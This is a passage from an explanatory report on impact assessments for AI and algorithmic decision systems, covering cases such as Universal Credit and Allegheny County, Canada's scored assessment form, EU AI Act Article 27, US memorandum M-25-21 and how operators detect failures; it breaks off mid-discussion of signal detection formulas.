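# Sociotechnical impact assessment for AI systems: contestability, detection of failure, override and dependency

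## What an impact assessment examines besides accuracy

An impact assessment is a documented examination of the effects a system is likely to have on people and society. An organisation makes one before it starts using the system, and revises it during use, to decide whether and how to use the system. An assessment of an AI system is sociotechnical, which means that it covers the software together with the people who work with it, their rules and workload, and the institutions around them. An accuracy test only compares the system's outputs with the right answers.

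Four roles recur in impact assessments. The provider develops or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The operator is the person who works with the outputs or supervises the system. The affected person is someone the system helps make decisions about, or someone who bears the consequences of those decisions.

### Errors and impacts

An error is a wrong output. An impact is what then happens to someone. Either can occur without the other.

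Universal Credit, a British social security benefit, shows how an accurate system can do harm, although its calculator follows fixed rules and contains no AI. The calculator sets each monthly award from the wages employers report during an "assessment period", which starts on the same day of the month as the person's original claim. When payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday, employers pay early. Some claimants then have two wages counted in one period and none in the next, so their award falls sharply and then rises. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found nothing inaccurate in the pay data and agreed with the government that the regulations required this calculation. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant and one of the four claimants in the case, received £370.53 for a period with one wage, £148.95 for one with two and £880.81 for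 one with none. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and used a food bank.

The swings in the award leave a claimant worse off over the year. A working parent may earn a "work allowance" *A* in each period before the award shrinks by 63p for every further pound. Over two ordinary months with a monthly wage *W*, the deductions come to 2 × 0.63(*W* − *A*). If both wages fall in one period, the deduction is 0.63(2*W* − *A*), and the claimant loses 0.63*A* because the allowance for the other period goes unused. At the £192 allowance that the court recorded for 2018, that is about £121 each time. A claimant with a month-end payday and a matching assessment period had this happen four times that year and so lost about £484, close to the £500 that another claimant, Danielle Johnson, said she was losing.

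Possibly 85,000 claimants were in this position, and the court held that the government's refusal to fix the problem was irrational. An accuracy test would have missed the problem because there was no wrong output to count. An impact assessment might have caught it, since following one monthly-paid parent through a calendar year would have revealed it. At a workshop in 2012, officials estimated that weekends and bank holidays would shift 30 million benefit payments a year, but the court found nothing in the papers to show that anyone had told the minister what effect early wages would have.

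Using a predictive model also changes the outcomes against which people later check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that rations radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The hospital treats the patients who a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

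As an invented example, suppose the two groups are the same size. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 per cent survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without. While the hospital treats everyone, 55 per cent of all patients survive. The model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (with ties counting half), is 0.65. Once the hospital follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, survival drops to 45 per cent and the AUC rises to 0.75. The model looks better because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often.

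Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. They leave more complex settings to later work. They recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get the model.

An AI system's error can have no impact, though clean examples are rare. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. The tool flagged cases above a threshold for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. A fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that staff had investigated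 57 per cent of the cases that the tool should not have flagged, while the wrong flag led to no investigation in the other 43 per cent.

That is a partial success at best. Staff also declined 34 per cent of all flagged cases, so the nine-point gap is a better measure of their discernment than the 43 per cent. "Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which could itself have been a wrong estimate of the child's risk. Still, the workers had the phone call and the county's records as well as the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason they could depart from it. The same faulty software might well have led to more misdirected investigations in an office without those records.

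### From environmental statements to AI

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to attach a detailed statement to any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The older wording, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information* (2015), required officials to describe the environmental impact, unavoidable adverse effects, alternatives and any irreversible commitments of resources. The current U.S. Code requires agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects and a reasonable range of alternatives. If one alternative is to take no action, agencies must also analyze the harm that inaction would do.

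*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) traces impact assessment from environmental uses to social, cultural, human rights and privacy assessments, and then to algorithms. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the environmental version as the blueprint and also cites the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights and the US Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a framework for public agencies that use algorithms. According to *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022), such assessments were modelled on the statement builders must file before construction. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, followed in May 2025. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI,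 and recommends assessment from design through to use (International Organization for Standardization, 2025).

The history of environmental impact assessment suggests that it matters who can enforce the duty to assess. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that how a regime structures accountability matters more than what it requires an assessment to contain. For instance, American assessments began to cover environmental racism only after public pressure, lawsuits and an executive order.

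### The steps, worked through for a benefits agency

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, or 500 a day over 20 working days. A software company supplies a tool that recommends refusing 2,000 of the monthly claims, including 300 from people who are entitled to the money. Caseworkers review every recommended refusal before the agency issues it, so they see about 100 a day, 15 of them wrong. The company is the provider, the agency is the deployer, the caseworkers are the operators and the claimants are the affected people.

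Even if the tool handled the other 8,000 claims correctly, making it 97 per cent accurate overall, 15 per cent of its 2,000 recommended refusals would be wrong. What happens to those 300 people depends on the caseworkers, the appeal route and how long a household can go without the payment.

The *Voluntary Guidelines on Biodiversity-Inclusive Environmental Impact Assessment* of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an environmental treaty, refer to an "internationally accepted sequence" of steps. Legal scholars and judges adapted much of this sequence to public authorities' algorithms in the European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a template for legislators rather than binding law.

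The first step is screening, which the *EIA Training Resource Manual* (2002) defines as deciding whether a proposal needs an assessment and in how much detail. Screening would exclude a spell-checker but not the agency's tool, because the European Law Institute lists systems that determine eligibility for social security as typical candidates for a compulsory assessment.

Scoping then identifies the issues and people that matter. For the agency, those people are claimants, their children, their landlords, and the advice charities that will take claimants' calls. This step matters because the assessors will not study an effect that nobody listed. In the Universal Credit case, someone could have raised the question of paydays during scoping.

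Next the assessors describe the present situation, which the older environmental rules in the Code of Federal Regulations called the "affected environment". To judge whether the tool would help, the agency needs to know how many claims its caseworkers wrongly refuse without it, and how long claimants wait. If the staff alone wrongly refuse more than 300 people a month, the tool may be an improvement even with its errors.

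The assessors also compare the tool with alternatives, which must include not deploying it. For example, the agency could hire more caseworkers, or it could use the tool only to speed up approvals and leave every refusal to people. Comparing the tool only with a slightly different version of it is not enough.

Then they judge how severe each impact would be. Severity has three parts:

- scale, or how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it
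- scope, or how many people suffer it
- reversibility, or how far anyone can put those people back where they were

If a wrong refusal delays a payment and the agency corrects it within a week, the harm is small in scale and mostly reversible. An eviction caused by the same refusal is grave, and the household cannot recover the flat through back-payment. The scope could reach 300 households a month if caseworkers caught none of the errors. The likelihood of a harm is a separate question, and multiplying everything into one score can hide a rare but permanent harm among many trivial ones. The European Law Institute has authorities consider the severity, duration and reversibility of both direct and indirect impacts.

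Reversibility is easy to overestimate. *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that acted for three of the four claimants, describes the changes that followed the judgment. New rules took effect on 16 November 2020. Staff applied them by hand at first, and the computer has done so since August 2021. But the rules covered only assessment periods that began on or after 16 November 2020. For earlier losses, CPAG encouraged advisers to seek a reconsideration and then appeal.

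What assessors can record also differs from what people suffer. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) quotes Metcalf and colleagues' finding that the "impacts" in algorithmic assessments are constructs that stand in for harms. The agency can count days of delayed payment much more easily than skipped meals. A team could also shorten the recorded delay without helping anyone, for example by restarting the count whenever it requests a document.

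Mitigation covers measures that prevent, reduce or repair the harm, such as a second review for claimants with children or an emergency payment during an appeal. A named official should then be able to approve the tool, approve it with conditions or reject it. Under the principles of the International Association for Impact Assessment, the process "should inform decision making", which is possible only if the agency has not already signed the contract.

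Assessment continues after the system is deployed. The Model Rules require the authority to review the system after six months of use and every two years after that. The authority must review it sooner if there are signs of serious unforeseen harm, or if a change in the software, the context or the staff might cause such harm. Staff changes are a sensible reason for an earlier review. The Allegheny workers had learned to judge calls before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

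### How it differs from other checks

An impact assessment is different from the checks organisations already run on software. Accuracy testing, for example, would give the agency its figure of 300 wrong recommendations in 2,000, which the assessors need as an input to their own work.

Risk management is the continuing work of finding and treating threats to an organisation's aims. The agency's risk register might list bad press, legal costs and a data breach. But if a claimant who is entitled to support is refused and gives up, the agency saves money in a narrow sense, so the register may omit her case. ISO presents ISO/IEC 42005, which focuses on people and society, as a complement to its standards for AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes guidance on fitting the assessment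 into an organisation's risk management, and has headings for affected parties, system failures and foreseeable misuse.

An auditor checks something that already exists against set criteria, and should be independent of whoever made it. For example, an auditor could check whether caseworkers open each file before they confirm a refusal. The impact assessment can also be audited. Under the Model Rules, the authority's report on a high-risk system goes to an independent expert board, which may inspect the source code and test the system.

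Product certification confirms that a product meets a stated standard, typically for all buyers at once. The provider's certificate would be the same whether the agency employed ten caseworkers or two hundred, but the effect on claimants would differ. The European Law Institute states that an impact assessment is "not a licensing procedure". It ends in a report, and the authority keeps its discretion over whether to use the system.

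### Four properties and who pays when they are missing

The Model Rules include questions for authorities about over-reliance by staff, human control, redress and fall-back plans. These questions concern four properties of a deployed system that an accuracy figure does not measure.

Detection means that an operator notices when an output is wrong or the whole system has failed. Without it, the harm falls on the affected person. Up to 300 claimants a month receive refusals that everyone at the agency believes are sound, so the agency has no reason to review them.

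Override means that an operator replaces or disregards an output, or stops the system. A caseworker may see that the system has wrongly refused a claim but lack the authority, the time or the software control to change the decision. The claimant then loses the money, and the caseworker may take the blame for a decision she had no real power over.

Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision before someone with the power and information to change it. Without it, any mistake the caseworkers miss is final for the claimant. Successful challenges are also one of the few ways the deployer can learn which refusals were wrong.

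Dependency is the extent to which a service fails or worsens when the system is unavailable. High dependency is dangerous when there is no fallback (the procedure, staff and equipment needed to continue the service without the system). If the tool goes down and the agency cannot process claims by hand, 500 more people join the queue every working day, including those whose claims the tool would have handled correctly.

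## What assessment forms ask, how they score, and what they trigger

Most deployers assess impact by working through a form or a list of topics that a government or standards body wrote. The consequences of the answers matter as much as the questions, because an answer that triggers nothing is easy to forget. Canada's federal government has one of the most explicit designs. Officials answer a fixed questionnaire, and their total score determines which safeguards the department must provide.

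### Which systems Canada covers

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a set of rules for federal departments that took effect in 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. It applies to systems that a department developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020, if they make or support a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

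The assessment covers a system even when an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include a system that reviews benefits applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The invented benefits agency's tool works in nearly the same way, so a Canadian agency using it could not avoid the assessment by arguing that its caseworkers make the final decisions.

But the guide excludes systems that only automate calculations, or that apply rules set by legislation without replacing anyone's judgment, so departments don't have to assess a simple age check. The exclusion would probably also cover the Universal Credit calculator, which followed its regulations while Erin Barrett fell behind with her rent. A Canadian department running the same calculator could reasonably conclude that the directive did not require an assessment.

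### The questions

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each question is worth points, and more serious answers score higher.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
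| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the impact questions cover how far the effects of a decision could be reversed, how long they might last, and how badly someone could be hurt if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. Officials must also state whether some groups would suffer most from the system. Impact accounts for only 31 per cent of the possible risk points, slightly less than the 33 per cent for data, which covers where the system's data comes from and how sensitive it is.

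The question that addresses dependency directly is whether the department has planned a non-automated alternative that would be available during an extended outage. Another question concerns the consequences of not deploying the system, and one possible answer is that the department could not deliver the service. That answer should alarm assessors about the department's fallback, although the question appears among the reasons for automating.

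The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Procedural fairness includes audit trails, the reasons a system produces for its decisions, and the process for challenging a decision. A department can list clients or their representatives as consulted, but also its own legal and communications staff.

Officials who do not know the answer to any of these questions are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. Some questions, such as the one about bias in the training data, reduce this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and requiring an explanation. For the rest, it would be safer to give an unknown risk the highest score until somebody finds out the answer.

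### How one mitigation point can change the level

The total of the risk answers is the raw impact score, *R*, and the total of the mitigation answers is the mitigation score, *M*. The threshold for a deduction is 80 per cent of 77 points, or 61.6. Below it, the current score equals *R*. At or above it, the current score is 0.85*R*. Dividing the current score by 169 gives a percentage, which falls into one of four levels:

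- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

Suppose the invented benefits agency is a Canadian department and its tool has a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, which puts the tool in Level III. If the agency has 62 mitigation points, the tool's score falls by 15 per cent to 76.5, which is 45 per cent of 169 and puts the tool in Level II. With 61 points, the tool gets no deduction and stays in Level III.

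An agency gets the deduction only if it scores at least 62 of the 77 points, and a higher score doesn't increase the deduction. It also matters little which points the agency earns. The consultation questions are worth 10 points, so an agency could score nothing on them and still reach the threshold with 62 of the remaining 67.

For many raw scores, the deduction does not change the level. The table below assumes whole-number scores and leaves out a few that fall between the published percentage bands.

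| Level before the deduction | Raw scores in the level | Raw scores that drop one level |
|---|---|---|
| II | 44 to 84 | 44 to 49 |
| III | 87 to 126 | 87 to 99 |
| IV | 129 to 169 | 129 to 149 |

The rule matters most for the riskiest systems, which is strange for a scheme that is supposed to be most careful with them. Six of the 41 scores in Level II can drop a level, compared with 21 of the 41 in Level IV, because the rule deducts 15 per cent of the score and so takes more points from higher scores.

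### What the level changes

The level would matter little if it were only a label, but the directive attaches different duties to each one. These are the main differences in the 2023 text:

| Level | Who may make the final decision | Outside review | Training | Continuity plan | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The system | None | None | None | None |
| II | The system | At least one expert | Documentation | None | None |
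| III | A human | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | Required | Deputy head |
| IV | A human | At least two experts | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Required | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a person intervenes, so a final signature alone is not enough.

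Moving from Level II to Level III adds four requirements: a human decision-maker, a continuity plan, compulsory courses and a senior official's approval of the system. The benefits agency with 62 mitigation points would avoid all four. It could let the tool refuse claims by itself, and the 300 entitled people the tool wrongly rejects each month would receive refusals that no caseworker had checked.

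Removing the caseworkers would change how the agency uses the system, so the agency would have to update its assessment. Its answer about the type of automation would change from partial to full, which might add points. But with the deduction, the agency would stay in Level II until its raw score passed 99, about nine points above its current one.

An agency earns some of the mitigation points for privacy measures, such as removing identifying details from data, which do not help a claimant whom the tool has wrongly refused. These points still count toward a deduction that removes the human check. Points for a recourse process are more relevant, but an appeal comes after the refusal and only helps claimants who make one.

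The deduction is defensible because a department that has tested its data and built an appeal route probably runs a safer system, and the prospect of lighter duties gives it a reason to do that work early. The 80 per cent threshold also prevents a department from earning the deduction with two or three token measures. A deduction that grew with each point would avoid the sudden change at 62. A better option would be to keep the deduction but never let it remove the requirement for a human decision.

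Safeguards that the department reports on the form can earn the deduction, which lowers its score. Carrying out the duties that follow from the resulting level does not lower the score further. If the agency is placed in Level III and gives every refusal to a caseworker, as that level requires, it remains in Level III. Otherwise it could use the caseworkers to reach Level II and then dismiss them because Level II does not require them.

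A new assessment with updated information can change the level. Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second version. A department that scored 61 on mitigation the first time would know exactly how far short it was. It could reach Level II legitimately by adding one real safeguard, but it could also get there by describing an existing safeguard more generously.

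### How a department filled in the form

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how much an assessment depends on the officials who choose the answers. The department was designing an AI assistant for the compensation agents who resolve federal employees' pay problems, many caused by the Phoenix pay system. The assistant would gather the facts of a case and recommend what to do, starting with cases more than 365 days old. In early use, agents had spent an average of 22 per cent less time on each case.

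The department used an older version of the form, with different point totals. The raw score was 54, and the 15 per cent deduction reduced it to 46, which falls in Level II.

Several of the answers are hard to reconcile with the experience of employees whose pay was wrong. The department rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact", worth one point, citing cost savings and faster case resolution. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation covers only compensation agents, who it said would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction. It expected the effects of a decision to be brief because staff could correct an incorrect transaction, but they might not be brief for an employee who has already waited a year for a correction.

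The form allowed the department to assess the benefits to its staff where the question was about harm to the people with pay problems, and those ratings fed directly into the level. None of this shows that the assistant was harmful. It was a prototype, the agents kept control of each decision, and it may well have shortened the queue.

The department also chose to give the agents control. The published result lists the duties for Level II, which allows a system to make decisions without direct human involvement and requires no continuity plan. If the assistant had failed, the agents could presumably have looked up the information by hand, as they were already doing. That would become less certain after the agents had relied on the assistant for several years.

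The newer form gives officials more room to explain each impact and the measures that address it. This should help outside readers spot mismatched answers, although officials still choose the rating.

### What changed in June 2025

The directive was last amended on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). According to *SCITUS*, a framework for applying AI rules across Canada (Etemad, 2026), systems that departments had developed or bought before then had until 24 June 2026 to comply, so the amended text now covers older systems too.

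The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets a consultation draft of the directive beside the 2023 wording. Three of the differences bear on contestability, detection of failure, override and dependency.

The 2023 directive required departments to give clients "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". That wording creates no new way to challenge a decision, and a slow or confusing appeal would satisfy it. The draft required departments to tell clients about their options and to make sure that these were "timely, effective, and easy to access". This could be a substantial change for the benefits agency, because an appeal that takes eight months would meet the 2023 requirement but would not be timely for someone who owes rent now.

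The 2023 directive required departments to document the system's decisions and monitor outcomes, but it had no separate duty to record complaints or overrides. Under the draft, departments would have to document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. The benefits agency could use an override log to count how many of the 2,000 recommended refusals its caseworkers had reversed each month, but not to find the wrong refusals they had confirmed. To find those, the agency would need a second person to recheck a sample of confirmed refusals without seeing the first caseworker's decision.

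The draft also removed the duty to plan for business continuity at Levels III and IV, along with its row in the table of requirements.

The continuity duty may have survived the consultation on the draft and still be in the directive itself. The 2023 text had three duties between the analysis of effects on different population groups and the consultation with lawyers: training, continuity and security. The draft had only training and security there. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance from May 2026 refers to the population analysis as subsection 6.3.8 of the current directive and the legal consultation as 6.3.12, which again leaves room for three duties, although the third could be a different duty.

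The numbering also suggests, though less strongly, that the new record of complaints and overrides was adopted, because the current directive has more items before the population analysis than the 2023 text did. The evidence on recourse suggests the opposite, since the guidance describes the baseline duty as providing "applicable recourse options", which is closer to the old wording than to the draft's promise of timely and effective ones. The draft is therefore not a reliable source for a department's duties on any of these three subjects.

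The guidance confirms that human involvement still rises with the level and that recourse is required at every level. The draft kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also added that people could override the system at Levels I and II, where the 2023 text had said only that decisions could be made without direct human involvement.

The form that accompanied the 2025 changes included the question about a non-automated alternative. Asking about an alternative is much weaker than requiring one, because an agency can answer that it has none, accept any effect on its score, and still deploy the system.

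### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment has no points or levels. The Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, except for systems that manage critical infrastructure. It also falls on any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a high-risk recruitment system does not have to carry out this assessment.

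The assessment has six parts. A deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people whom the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

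For the benefits agency, the fourth part would have to include the harm to a household that wrongly loses its payment. The fifth would describe the caseworkers' review. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, but Article 27 does not limit how many cases a caseworker handles or set the share of errors she should catch. The agency could accurately report that staff review all 100 recommended refusals a day even if they had two minutes for each.

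The deployer has to describe complaint arrangements as part of the response to a harm that has already occurred, but other laws determine whether a person has a right to contest the decision. The form has no separate item for what happens when the system becomes unavailable. A careful agency would identify an outage as a risk of harm to claimants, but an agency could complete all six parts without mentioning the 500 claims that would arrive on each day of an outage.

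After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. Article 27 also requires the European Commission's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire for this purpose. A good template could fill some of the gaps, for instance by including a question about how staff would continue the service by hand. If the template is poor, deployers could end up filling in the six descriptions with standard text.

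In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work for a second office with the same staffing and claimants. Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier because the provider cannot know how many caseworkers an agency will employ. The deployer must update any part of its assessment that it considers out of date.

The duty does not apply yet. As Etemad notes, an amendment in mid-2026 postponed the Act's obligations for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, Article 27 describes what European agencies will have to do but provides no evidence of how well they do it.

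### The minimum practices in the United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which divides US federal agencies' AI into "high-impact" and everything else. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agencies have neither Canada's graduated scale nor Article 27's list of descriptions.

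Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, and monitor performance and adverse effects. They must also train the people who use the system, provide human oversight and a way to intervene, offer remedies or appeals, and gather feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment is therefore one of seven practices, and an agency cannot use a good result to avoid the other six. This is the clearest advantage over the Canadian deduction. In the assessment, the agency records the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, a schedule for reassessment, and an independent review. An official must also accept the remaining risk.

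On override, the memorandum requires human oversight suited to the high-impact use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. On contestability, people affected by an AI-enabled decision should have access to timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. This goes further than Article 27, which only requires deployers to describe their complaint arrangements. "When appropriate" leaves agencies some discretion over who can appeal.

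The memorandum supports detection of failure indirectly, through training and monitoring. An agency could use its monitoring to find out how often staff accept a wrong output, but the memorandum does not require this. An agency that read it narrowly could track only the system's accuracy and consider that sufficient.

Agencies had a year to apply the practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. This is a stronger sanction than anything in the Canadian form. An agency that has to switch off its tool needs another way to deliver the service, and the minimum practices do not directly address this problem. A fail-safe may stop the tool from issuing more wrong refusals, but somebody must still process the claims. An agency without a fallback has a strong reason to argue that its tool complies, or to seek a waiver.

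An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground seems likely to suit agencies that depend most on a tool, because switching it off impedes operations most where nobody can do the work without it.

### Two voluntary methods

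The ISO/IEC 42005 standard, which has to suit organisations as different as hospitals and shops, describes how to run an assessment process and what to document. An organisation should decide when to assess a system, who is responsible and who approves the result, and should set its own thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. The documentation covers the system's purpose, data and model, the setting in which people will use it, the parties it affects, and its likely benefits and harms.

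This flexibility makes it hard to say what the standard would change at the benefits agency. Unlike Article 27, the standard gives assessors an obvious place to consider an outage or an unnoticed fault, under its heading on system failures. But the agency would choose the depth of the analysis and the threshold for concern, and there is no score that would require it to keep a caseworker. It could also skip a topic without breaking a rule, because the standard contains guidance, not requirements.

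The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. It is a four-part method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It accompanies the Council's treaty on AI but is not binding.

Assessors begin with a context-based risk analysis, which covers where people will use the system, how its developers built it and how the organisation will deploy it. This helps them decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary. They also plan how to involve the people the system may affect. In the risk and impact assessment, they judge the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of possible harms. Finally, they draw up a mitigation plan, which includes access to remedies for people who are harmed.

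HUDERIA's main strength is that it makes involving affected people a distinct part of the method. A Canadian department, by contrast, can earn its deduction without any consultation points. Claimants would readily mention late rent, and might well ask what happens to their payments when the computer goes down. HUDERIA has no dedicated step for asking that question or for testing whether caseworkers notice errors, so both depend on who takes part.

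### The instruments against the four properties

These instruments focus most on override and contestability, as one would expect since most of them grew out of administrative law and human rights. They cover detection less well. Several require training or monitoring that could help an operator notice a wrong output, but none sets a minimum share of errors that operators must catch. They cover dependency least consistently, and only Canada's 2023 text clearly required a plan for continuing the service without the system.

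In the table, "partial" means that an instrument touches on the property but does not require the deployer to secure it, and "gap" means that the instrument has no specific provision for the property.

| Instrument | Detection | Override | Contestability | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 directive | Partial: monitoring at all levels, training from Level II | Human final decision at Levels III and IV; gap at I and II | Partial: existing recourse options, with reasons for refusals from Level II | Continuity plan at Levels III and IV; gap at I and II |
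| Canada, directive since June 2025 | Partial: testing and monitoring | Human involvement increases with the level | Recourse at all levels | Partial: a question on the form; the continuity duty may remain |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Partial: description of human oversight | Partial: description of human oversight | Partial: description of complaint arrangements | Gap |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Partial: monitoring and training | Human oversight and intervention, with a fail-safe where practicable | Human review, and appeal when appropriate | Gap: a fail-safe, but no plan for continuing the service |
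| ISO/IEC 42005 (voluntary) | Partial: system failures are a topic | Gap | Gap | Partial: system failures are a topic |
| HUDERIA (voluntary) | Gap | Gap | Partial: access to remedies in the mitigation plan | Gap |

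## Whether operators can detect that the system has failed

Requiring a human to make the final decision protects claimants only if that person notices when the tool is wrong. In the hypothetical benefits agency, caseworkers review 2,000 recommended refusals a month, of which 300 are wrong. The agency can measure how many of these errors its caseworkers catch, and experiments on similar tasks suggest that it should do so before relying on their review.

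### What there is to notice

Sometimes the operator has to notice a single wrong output. For example, a tool might recommend refusing a claim because of a £3,000 monthly wage, but the payslip in the file shows £300. A caseworker who opens the payslip can see the mistake without knowing how the tool works.

A pattern of wrong outputs is harder to spot, because each output can look plausible. Suppose the tool misreads one large employer's new payslips and counts every wage twice. Each resulting refusal looks like any other refusal for excess income, and a caseworker may see only one or two a week. Someone who sorted a month's refusals by employer would find the fault quickly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies combined data and can have the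 system retrained. Caseworkers with a queue of individual files can only do real-time oversight.

A silent failure produces no error message, so operators can easily miss it. After an update, for example, the tool might stop processing claims with photographed documents and leave 50 a day in a folder that nobody opens. The caseworkers' queue would get a little shorter, and the only clue would be that 450 claims come out each day instead of 500. Silent failures lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that a tool did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers distinguish these from errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice.

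Detecting failure is different from explainability, which is how well people can understand how a system reached an output. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, argues that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal the unusual cases that a system handles badly. For example, "Refused because monthly income is £3,000" is a clear explanation even when the refusal is wrong because the income figure is incorrect. The explanation helps if it prompts the caseworker to check the payslip, but not if she accepts it without checking.

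Automatic monitoring software watches the system and alerts staff when a measure leaves its normal range. It would be the best defence against the folder of lost claims, since counting claims in and out would expose the problem on the first day. It would do little about the 300 wrong refusals, because a tool that makes the same share of mistakes every month produces steady numbers that trigger no alert.

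### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for a dispute

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she disputes outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory starts from the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of wrong outputs that the operator disputes, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of right outputs that she disputes. Suppose the agency's caseworkers have a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They dispute 120 of the 300 wrong refusals and 85 of the 1,700 right ones, so 59 per cent of their 205 disputes are justified. They confirm the other 180 wrong refusals, which then go out.

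Each file can be thought of as giving the caseworker some amount of suspicion. Wrong refusals give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, and she disputes any file that exceeds her threshold. If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) apply:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

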